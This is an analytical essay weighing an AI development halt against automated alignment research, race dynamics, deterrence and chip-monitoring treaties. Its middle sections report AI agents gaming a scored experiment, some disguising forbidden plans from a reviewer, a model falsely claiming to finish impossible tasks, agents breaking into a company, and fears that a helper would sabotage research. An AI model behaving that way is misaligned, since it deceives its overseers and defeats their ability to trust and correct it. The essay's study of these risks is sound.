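The case for this premise rests on comparisons with how people treat smaller dangers. According to Scher and colleagues, governments impose stringent safeguards, for instance in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The reviewer in The Argument explains Yudkowsky's impatience with cautious colleagues by saying that if you think an aeroplane has an even chance of crashing,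 you ground it before letting the engineers run their tests.

I think these comparisons show that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far too high to accept in order to get AI's benefits a little sooner.

But a passenger who refuses the jump is completely safe and loses only five minutes, and an airline has full power to ground its aeroplane. In the rule's terms, r1 is close to zero and success is certain. A halt has none of these advantages. The nuclear comparison is closer, but governments mostly let reactors run and require operators to prove their safeguards. That comparison supports a halt only if AI developers cannot pass an equivalent test.

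A high estimate of the risk does not settle whether to halt AI development. Amodei opposes a halt, though Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. He may be mistaken, but showing that would take an argument about the alternatives to a halt, because his estimate is already as high as the argument needs. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more careful on this point. It concludes that the risk calls for "urgent further investigation and precautionary measures" and leaves open which ones.

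The missing premise is that no measure short of a halt would reduce the risk enough. An AI researcher says in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that other measures "may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level". If that is false, the moderate should compare a halt with those measures rather than with doing nothing. Suppose better-funded safety research and some pacing would cut the moderate's risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and that pursuing a halt would mean giving them up. Then r0 is 0.04, which is lower than the 0.05 that remains after a successful halt, so pursuing a halt would not be justified however likely it was to succeed.

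Scher and colleagues reject less drastic measures largely because nobody, regulators included, knows how to align advanced AI. That is a good reason for someone who shares their pessimism. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent needs a different reason, since they presumably expect that somebody will solve alignment in time or that superintelligence will not come. Scher and colleagues also qualify their position. They concede that using AI to automate alignment research "might work", though they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

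How strongly a 10 per cent risk supports a halt depends on how a person arrives at that estimate. Some people think there is one chance in ten that MIRI is right about nearly everything and nine in ten that the danger is slight. On their view, ordinary safety work would mostly help if the danger was already slight, and a halt might be the only thing that would help if MIRI is right. Others think the problem is hard but that developers will probably solve it, and they expect each improvement in safety work to reduce the risk. The first group therefore has a much stronger reason to want a halt.

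In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's overview, one commenter thought that AI takeover would look about three times less likely if developers had three years to work with near-human systems before those systems became obviously superintelligent. According to a comment in the thread, the crux is whether it is more valuable to improve the odds of survival in such a window or to steer towards a pause, and nobody can be very confident about the period in between.

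A moderate who cannot settle that question can still look for ways to lose less if the attempt fails. MIRI proposes that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking AI chips at home. They would negotiate limits on training only later. If talks collapsed at the first stage, little would be lost, and the moderate's position would resemble the bottom row of the table, where a 2 per cent chance of eventually reaching a halt is enough to justify trying. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* takes roughly this position. It strongly supports MIRI's "off switch" and preparations for a possible halt, but places most hope in strategies that do not need one.

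## Whether AI systems could do the missing alignment research

The best-known alternative to a halt is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Its supporters can agree with MIRI that present methods would fail on superintelligence, but they deny that dangerous systems must arrive before better methods do. MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers, but it means human researchers. A company could run thousands of AI researchers at once, day and night, and might finish the same work in a few years.

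### The plan

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a typical plan for automating alignment research, then criticise it. In this plan, developers first build AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor. The agents must be able to write code, run experiments and design tests for alignment research. The developers also confirm that the agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective.

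Many copies of this first agent then work with human researchers on aligning a slightly more capable successor. The team combines its evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the successor joins the workforce and helps to align the next system. People delegate more of the research in each round, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than humans at every relevant task. The hope is that if capability rises from today's models to superintelligence in small steps, the agents already at work will be able to do the research needed to make each step safe.

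Jan Leike proposed a plan of this kind in 2022, while he was at OpenAI, and the superintelligence team he later led there with Ilya Sutskever adopted it. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, neither of whom then worked for a frontier developer, published their own versions. OpenAI still has a related goal. It aims to have an AI researcher that can advance "deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

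### Agents that work towards a score

Anthropic has run the most direct tests. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it had nine Claude agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a safety problem that resembles people supervising a superintelligence. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on their own. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability the training recovered. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week.

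A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten known faults in AI models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying to beat the best score.

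The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which favours similar progress on every benchmark. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another gives 40 per cent, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

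For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the gains were often partial. In the two comparison runs on sycophancy that used the complete system, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues accept this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, but they think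 it shows that agents can search for methods on a scale that people cannot match. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

In one smaller experiment, which comes close to a single step of the plan, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent was trying to raise that same audit score, so the score probably overstates the improvement, and it covers only the ten faults.

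These experiments show that AI agents can already do useful alignment work when somebody has defined success in advance. They provide much less evidence about superintelligence. The agents mostly adapted published techniques. For example, 95 per cent of their methods against power seeking used a standard form of training on preferences between answers. Pessimists object that such training changes the behaviour developers can observe without giving them control over the system's goals. If they are right, a faster search among similar methods won't help. Nobody has a benchmark either for whether a system would turn on its makers once it was able to win. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults that tests can measure. They warn that some dangerous faults may be unknown, or too rare in present models for anyone to have built a test.

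### Agents that have to choose what to measure

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task. They obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for computing to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The scientists who had written the original paper then graded the agent's version.

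The human graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own automated reviewers rejected the drafts through dozens of rounds of revision and spotted many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did about as badly when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions.

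Two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and the test covered AI research in general rather than alignment. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study and failed in the other, which suggests that the tasks explain the different results. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise, whereas the agents in the second study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. The missing alignment research needs much of that judgement, because the field has not agreed on what would show that a superintelligence was safe.

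AI agents may not lack research judgement for long. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in the autumn, found that people still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. It also reported "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The plan to use AI for alignment research requires only that agents acquire research judgement before they, or their successors, become too dangerous to use.

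### Whether a useful helper would already be dangerous

Pessimists doubt that these abilities would come in that order. To work out how to align a superintelligence, a system would have to understand how AI systems acquire goals and how they might hide those goals and defeat human controls. A system that understood this could also deceive its supervisors. If it had goals they would reject, it would have a reason to sabotage the research or pass its goals on to its successor. Its makers would therefore have to solve a large part of the alignment problem before they could trust its help. Yudkowsky and Soares put some of their hope in cognitively enhanced people instead.

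Defenders answer that the first agent only has to help align a system slightly more capable than itself, and that its makers can restrict and watch it in case it is untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues took some of these precautions. They kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, had a separate copy of the same model approve each program before it ran, and searched the agents' records afterwards for cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results. However, the researchers acknowledge that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

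The events of 2026 give the pessimists some support. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when leading models could not yet produce a publishable answer to an open research question. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. AI systems have thus gained some dangerous abilities before good research judgement. But breaking into a company is far short of causing a catastrophe, and developers may still be able to contain a system that is dangerous in some ways and use it for research, though nobody knows how long that would remain possible.

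Taking small steps doesn't remove what MIRI calls the first critical try. At some point in the sequence, a system will be capable of taking power, and the safety assessment for that system has to be right. Mistakes can also accumulate. If each of ten steps had an independent 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be about 60 per cent. Real steps would not be independent, since good early work would make later steps safer and an early failure could corrupt everything after it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses the extreme case, in which an AI system designs its own successor with no human help. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that whether alignment could be solved under those conditions is "something we are least certain about".

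### Whether people could check the work

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are honest and do their best, the plan could still end with people confidently deploying a misaligned system. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear answers, but alignment has many tasks that depend on judgements people systematically get wrong. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they must run safer tests and judge how much the results reveal.

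Human researchers make such misjudgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers will not be looking for them. Eventually, the agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks in 29 per cent of cases.

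Results that share an assumption can also all be wrong together. Suppose that ten papers each find that a new system is safe, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance is 20 per cent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training, and reviewers may not notice which assumptions they share.

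Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make the agents' judgement more reliable. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to check the harder tasks. Developers could also break a hard judgement into easier parts, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim until the dispute comes down to a point that a person can decide, though existing debate methods don't handle shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues treat these as open research problems and propose experiments on them, such as testing whether non-experts with AI help can judge work that experts can grade.

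A halt would not remove this difficulty, but human researchers would make mistakes of a more familiar kind and have longer to find them. This advantage is hard to measure.

### Whether capabilities research would gain more

An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable, and pessimists expect capabilities research to speed up more. A developer who wants a model to be better at programming can train it, measure the improvement and try again the same day. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, whereas some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

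How much this matters depends on how far alignment research has to go. Let A be the years of alignment research still needed at the present pace, and C the years until dangerous systems arrive at the present pace. If AI makes alignment research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, the better methods arrive first when A / a is less than C / c, or:

a / c > A / C

In an invented example, dangerous systems are eight years away, but AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, which leaves four years. Someone who thinks alignment needs six more years of work needs AI to make that work only 1.5 times faster, so the plan can succeed even if AI speeds up capabilities research more. Someone who thinks it needs forty years needs a tenfold speed-up, which is five times the speed-up in capabilities research.

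The evidence on the two rates is lopsided. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR is very uncertain of this figure. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

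No comparable estimate exists for alignment research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reveal whether automation helps capabilities more than safety, and proposes new measures to find out. The objection is plausible, but nobody has shown how much more automation helps capabilities research than alignment research.

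Defenders can reply that companies partly choose the ratio. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports that Anthropic recently devoted about 6 per cent of its research computing to safety. A company could raise that share or hold capabilities research back. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Others would pause later, once the AI helpers are better.

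Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is based on the same reasoning. Amodei, the company's CEO, recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The plan also requires developers to be able to stop. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agents and the humans working with them might fail to find a way to align the next system, and know that they had failed. A company following the plan would then have to refrain from building that system, even if its competitors were about to build one.

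## Why one country or company stopping would not be enough

Deciding not to build a system it cannot align lets a developer protect people only if nobody else builds one. If one builder is enough to kill everyone, as pessimists think, a developer that drops out while others continue changes only who builds first, and perhaps when. The same is true of a country. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States. A national ban could stop every American company, but developers elsewhere could continue.

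Most people who want AI development to stop therefore want everyone to stop together. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this point about PauseAI, which it describes as the most extreme campaign group calling for a pause. PauseAI says it is mainly asking for an international pause under an enforced treaty, which China would also have to sign.

How much one developer reduces the risk of catastrophe by stopping depends on how large that risk is. Suppose two developers would each cause a catastrophe with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 10 per cent, the total risk is 19 per cent, and one developer's withdrawal lowers it to 10 per cent. If p is 95 per cent, a withdrawal lowers the total risk only from 99.75 to 95 per cent. A one-sided stop therefore offers much less to a pessimist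 than to a moderate.

### A two-player example

Two countries may both keep building even though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose that each chooses once whether to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 6 points. If one builds alone and keeps control, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both build, they are equally likely to come first, so each gets 6 on average. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p of catastrophe, which leaves both with 0. One country's expected score is then:

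| | The other stops | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 6 | 2 × (1 − p) |
| It builds | 10 × (1 − p) | 6 × (1 − p) |

If the other country builds, building is better unless catastrophe is certain, because the danger exists either way and a country that builds at least has a chance of winning. If the other country stops, stopping is better only when 6 is more than 10 × (1 − p), so p, the probability of catastrophe, must be above 0.4.

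If the risk is 10 per cent, building gives a country 9 points instead of 6 when the other stops, and 5.4 instead of 1.8 when the other builds. Each does better by building in either case, so both build and get 5.4, although both would get 6 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to stop would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

At a 50 per cent risk, a country that builds alone gets only 5 points, so neither wants to build if the other has stopped. But if both are already building, each gets 3 and would get only 1 by stopping alone. This is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and the countries can stay in the worse one even though both know it is worse. To leave it, each needs enough confidence that the other will stop. Stopping is the better choice if the chance that the other country stops is above 2(1 − p)/3p, which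 is 67 per cent when p is 0.5 but only 7 per cent when p is 0.9. At the higher risk, the prize is worth so little that a country loses almost nothing by giving it up.

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may be wrong. If one government puts the risk at 60 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, the second will build whether or not the first does. The first knows this, and by its own estimate it gets 2.4 points by building and 0.8 by stopping, so it joins a race that it expects to end in catastrophe. If the second government came to share the higher estimate, and each knew that the other held it, both could stop without either being tempted to cheat. Persuading leaders of the danger therefore makes an agreement easier to reach and easier to keep. Where leaders remain unpersuaded, the agreement needs penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

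### What the example leaves out

The threshold of 40 per cent comes from invented scores, and other reasonable scores change it a lot. If winning alone were worth 20 points, the risk would have to exceed 70 per cent to make stopping attractive. Political talk about the prize therefore matters. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a leader who believes that will accept a great deal of risk to come first. The example also treats catastrophe as only 2 points worse than coming second. If extinction scores −20 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 40 to about 13 per cent.

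It also leaves out the benefits of AI. If each country would get 8 points from building safely and still get 6 from stopping, both would prefer the race at any risk below 25 per cent, and there would be no dilemma for a treaty to solve. Someone who expects large benefits and a small risk can therefore accept the analysis and still oppose a halt.

Real countries are also unequal, and they can watch each other and change course. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models a leader and a laggard. The model includes the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about who would win. A player that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, and the model allows this loss to outweigh the value of winning. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four possible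 results. Both may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard hurries to overtake it. The last result cannot happen between the equal countries in the example above.

Companies face the same problem as countries, except that a government can order all the companies under its jurisdiction to stop at once, while no authority can give that order to the United States and China.

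### When developers can choose how careful to be

The example offers only two choices, but a developer can also build more slowly and take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds first. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

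Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, and that every team has chosen the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

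s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the winner, and e is the enmity between teams. If μ/(ne) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. The paper therefore suggests building trust and merging projects.

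Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the same two-team case, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own skill, because weak teams then know that they must take more risks to win. This is an argument against developers being open about their progress, although they also note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Governments would also need some openness to verify a halt.

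The model supports slowing down more clearly than it supports a halt. In the model, any team can make its system perfectly safe by accepting a lower chance of finishing first. Pessimists deny that developers have this option with present methods. If they are right, reducing competition would not be enough, because even a single unhurried project would fail.

### The case for keeping a careful developer ahead

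The model also helps explain the strongest argument against stopping alone. When every team knows how skilled the others are, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a bigger lead allows more care. Amodei reasons similarly about countries. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

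His case rests on his belief that careful companies can build AI safely. If they withdrew, others would build it instead. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects kept control of their systems, he expects they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

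Suppose a careful developer's system would have a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and a rival's 60 per cent. If the rival is certain to build, ensuring that the careful developer gets there first cuts the risk by 40 percentage points. Amodei adds that a leading company can spread good practice, because rivals adopt its safety measures to attract the same recruits, and that well-built AI can help defend against badly built AI. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi thinks the benefits don't justify the harm, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even its own standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

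How much care this strategy allows depends on the size of the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* similarly puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Kumari reports that Amodei wants to widen the lead over the next three to five years by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of model weights.

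American companies may have more room to slow down than these figures suggest. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not do this. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, according to the article. There is little evidence about how much copying helps, which makes the estimate uncertain. The estimate also covers only slower development and delayed releases, and an indefinite American halt would outlast any lead.

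### If nobody can control the system

A developer's confidence in its own care can also drive the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "Saviour's Trap". Let V be the value of winning, D the damage from a catastrophe and I the cost of building. A developer estimates the chance that its own system would be safe, π_self, and the chance that its rival's would be, π_rival. By its own reckoning, the advantage of leading over following is:

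π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

In an example with invented values, the prize for building first (V) is worth 10 points and a catastrophe (D) does 100 points of damage. A developer that gives itself a 90 per cent chance of building safely, and its rival 80 per cent, expects 9 points from the prize. It also expects to prevent 10 points of damage by building before the rival, because it thinks the rival is 10 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its belief that it is safer therefore gives it more reason to race than the prize does. If the rival also believes itself safer, both will race thinking they are protecting the world, and at least one will be wrong about being the safer developer.

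Pessimists reply to Amodei that nobody wins a race to build an uncontrollable system. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the winner faces the same danger of losing control as everyone else. It predicts that the winner will deploy an unsafe system before establishing control, because capabilities advance faster than safety checks during a race. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. This is a little unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes also mentions alignment risks in Chinese projects, but he has a point that Americans won't necessarily control an AI just because they own it.

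The reply is only as strong as the pessimist claim about methods. If the careful developer's risk is 95 per cent and the rival's is 97 per cent, coming first achieves almost nothing, and it hardly matters which government owns the company. But somebody will probably control superintelligence if the careful developer's risk is only 10 per cent, and then it matters a great deal who. A moderate who sees no prospect of an agreement therefore has a good reason to want the careful developer ahead.

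Some critics also question how much a Chinese lead would matter. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that authoritarian rule at home does not make a country a threat to others. That is correct, but Amodei also fears military domination. Bauschard addresses this fear more directly by asking which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a higher benchmark score still needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to build drones. His questions weaken the claim that a small lead would be decisive, but less so if superintelligence could quickly overcome such limits.

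Concern about concentrated power extends beyond China to AI companies. In January, Amodei named them as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A company that reaches superintelligence first needs some check on its power, even if it keeps control of the system.

### Promises to stop if others do

Some developers have said they would slow down or stop if their competitors did. Anthropic, for example, has said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers verifiably did the same. In the two-player example, a player who puts the risk above 40 per cent would prefer to stop if the other player did. But a developer that thinks the risk is low could make the same offer, hoping to build alone once its rivals had stopped. Verification is therefore essential, because rivals cannot otherwise tell whether the offer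 is sincere.

Two developers that both want to stop can still keep going if each waits for the other to stop first. They would need to stop on an agreed date or sign a commitment that takes effect once both have signed. With more developers, a single refusal would keep such a commitment from binding any of them. Competition law may also prevent companies from arranging a slowdown among themselves. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wants an exemption that would let companies in democratic countries agree on limits.

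These statements show that at least some developers would welcome a joint slowdown, and they give governments a reason to try to organise one. They are weaker evidence of support for a halt. A company that promises to pause temporarily has not agreed to stop for decades, and companies in democratic countries cannot promise a pause on China's behalf.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also restrain one another without trust or a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation modelled on nuclear deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals can threaten to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, so each state has less reason to try. The paper presents this as an analysis of a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not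 as a call for attacks.

Deterrence can work on a government that does not believe AI is dangerous. In the two-player example with a 10 per cent risk, a country gets 9 points by building alone and 6 if both stop. If sabotage would leave it with 2, stopping becomes the better choice once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The government only has to believe that its rivals would notice the project and could disrupt it.

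*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, partly because it slows both sides down, but warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. The paper also considers it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently, though it might delay the most advanced systems.

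A state might attack even without a planned system of deterrence. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A larger American lead might make this seem more urgent to them, so the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work could provoke an attack. A treaty would also need some threat behind it, but it could specify in advance which projects were forbidden and give each government a way to show that it had none.

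## What an international halt would have to contain

A treaty must define forbidden projects by something inspectors can measure, so that governments can show they have none. Nobody can measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence, so the main proposals restrict the chips and computation that go into training. The most detailed is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) includes it among the deals that the United States should try to negotiate after pausing its own AI research to buy time.

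### Limits on training

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit they call the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

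Proponents of a halt also want the limit in place before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a system exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive supervision. The same applies to a model that can do a large part of AI research by itself.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying and enforcing AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks in production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Governments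 could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory and shut down any plant they could not track. According to the paper, a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity required.

The chips already in use are harder to count. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to look for them through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Old chips would still be a problem even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because a hidden cluster large enough to train a superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it holds half of the world's chips or a hundredth.

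Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would go into registered data centres, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and more kinds of safe use.

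Nobody has yet shown that inspectors can reliably tell the two uses apart without seeing everything a data centre does. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* names three measures, any one of which would convince its author that checks on inference would slow secret training substantially:

- The operator proves that known tasks account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, so that little is left over for training.
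- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would interrupt a training run.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs to check them, leaving less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing data as room for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels.

A halt would require much greater sacrifices if the monitoring technology weren't ready. Governments that did not trust the monitoring could demand to see every task the chips perform, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), they could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the power was disconnected. This would be much simpler to check, but everyone would lose the use of the AI systems running on those chips.

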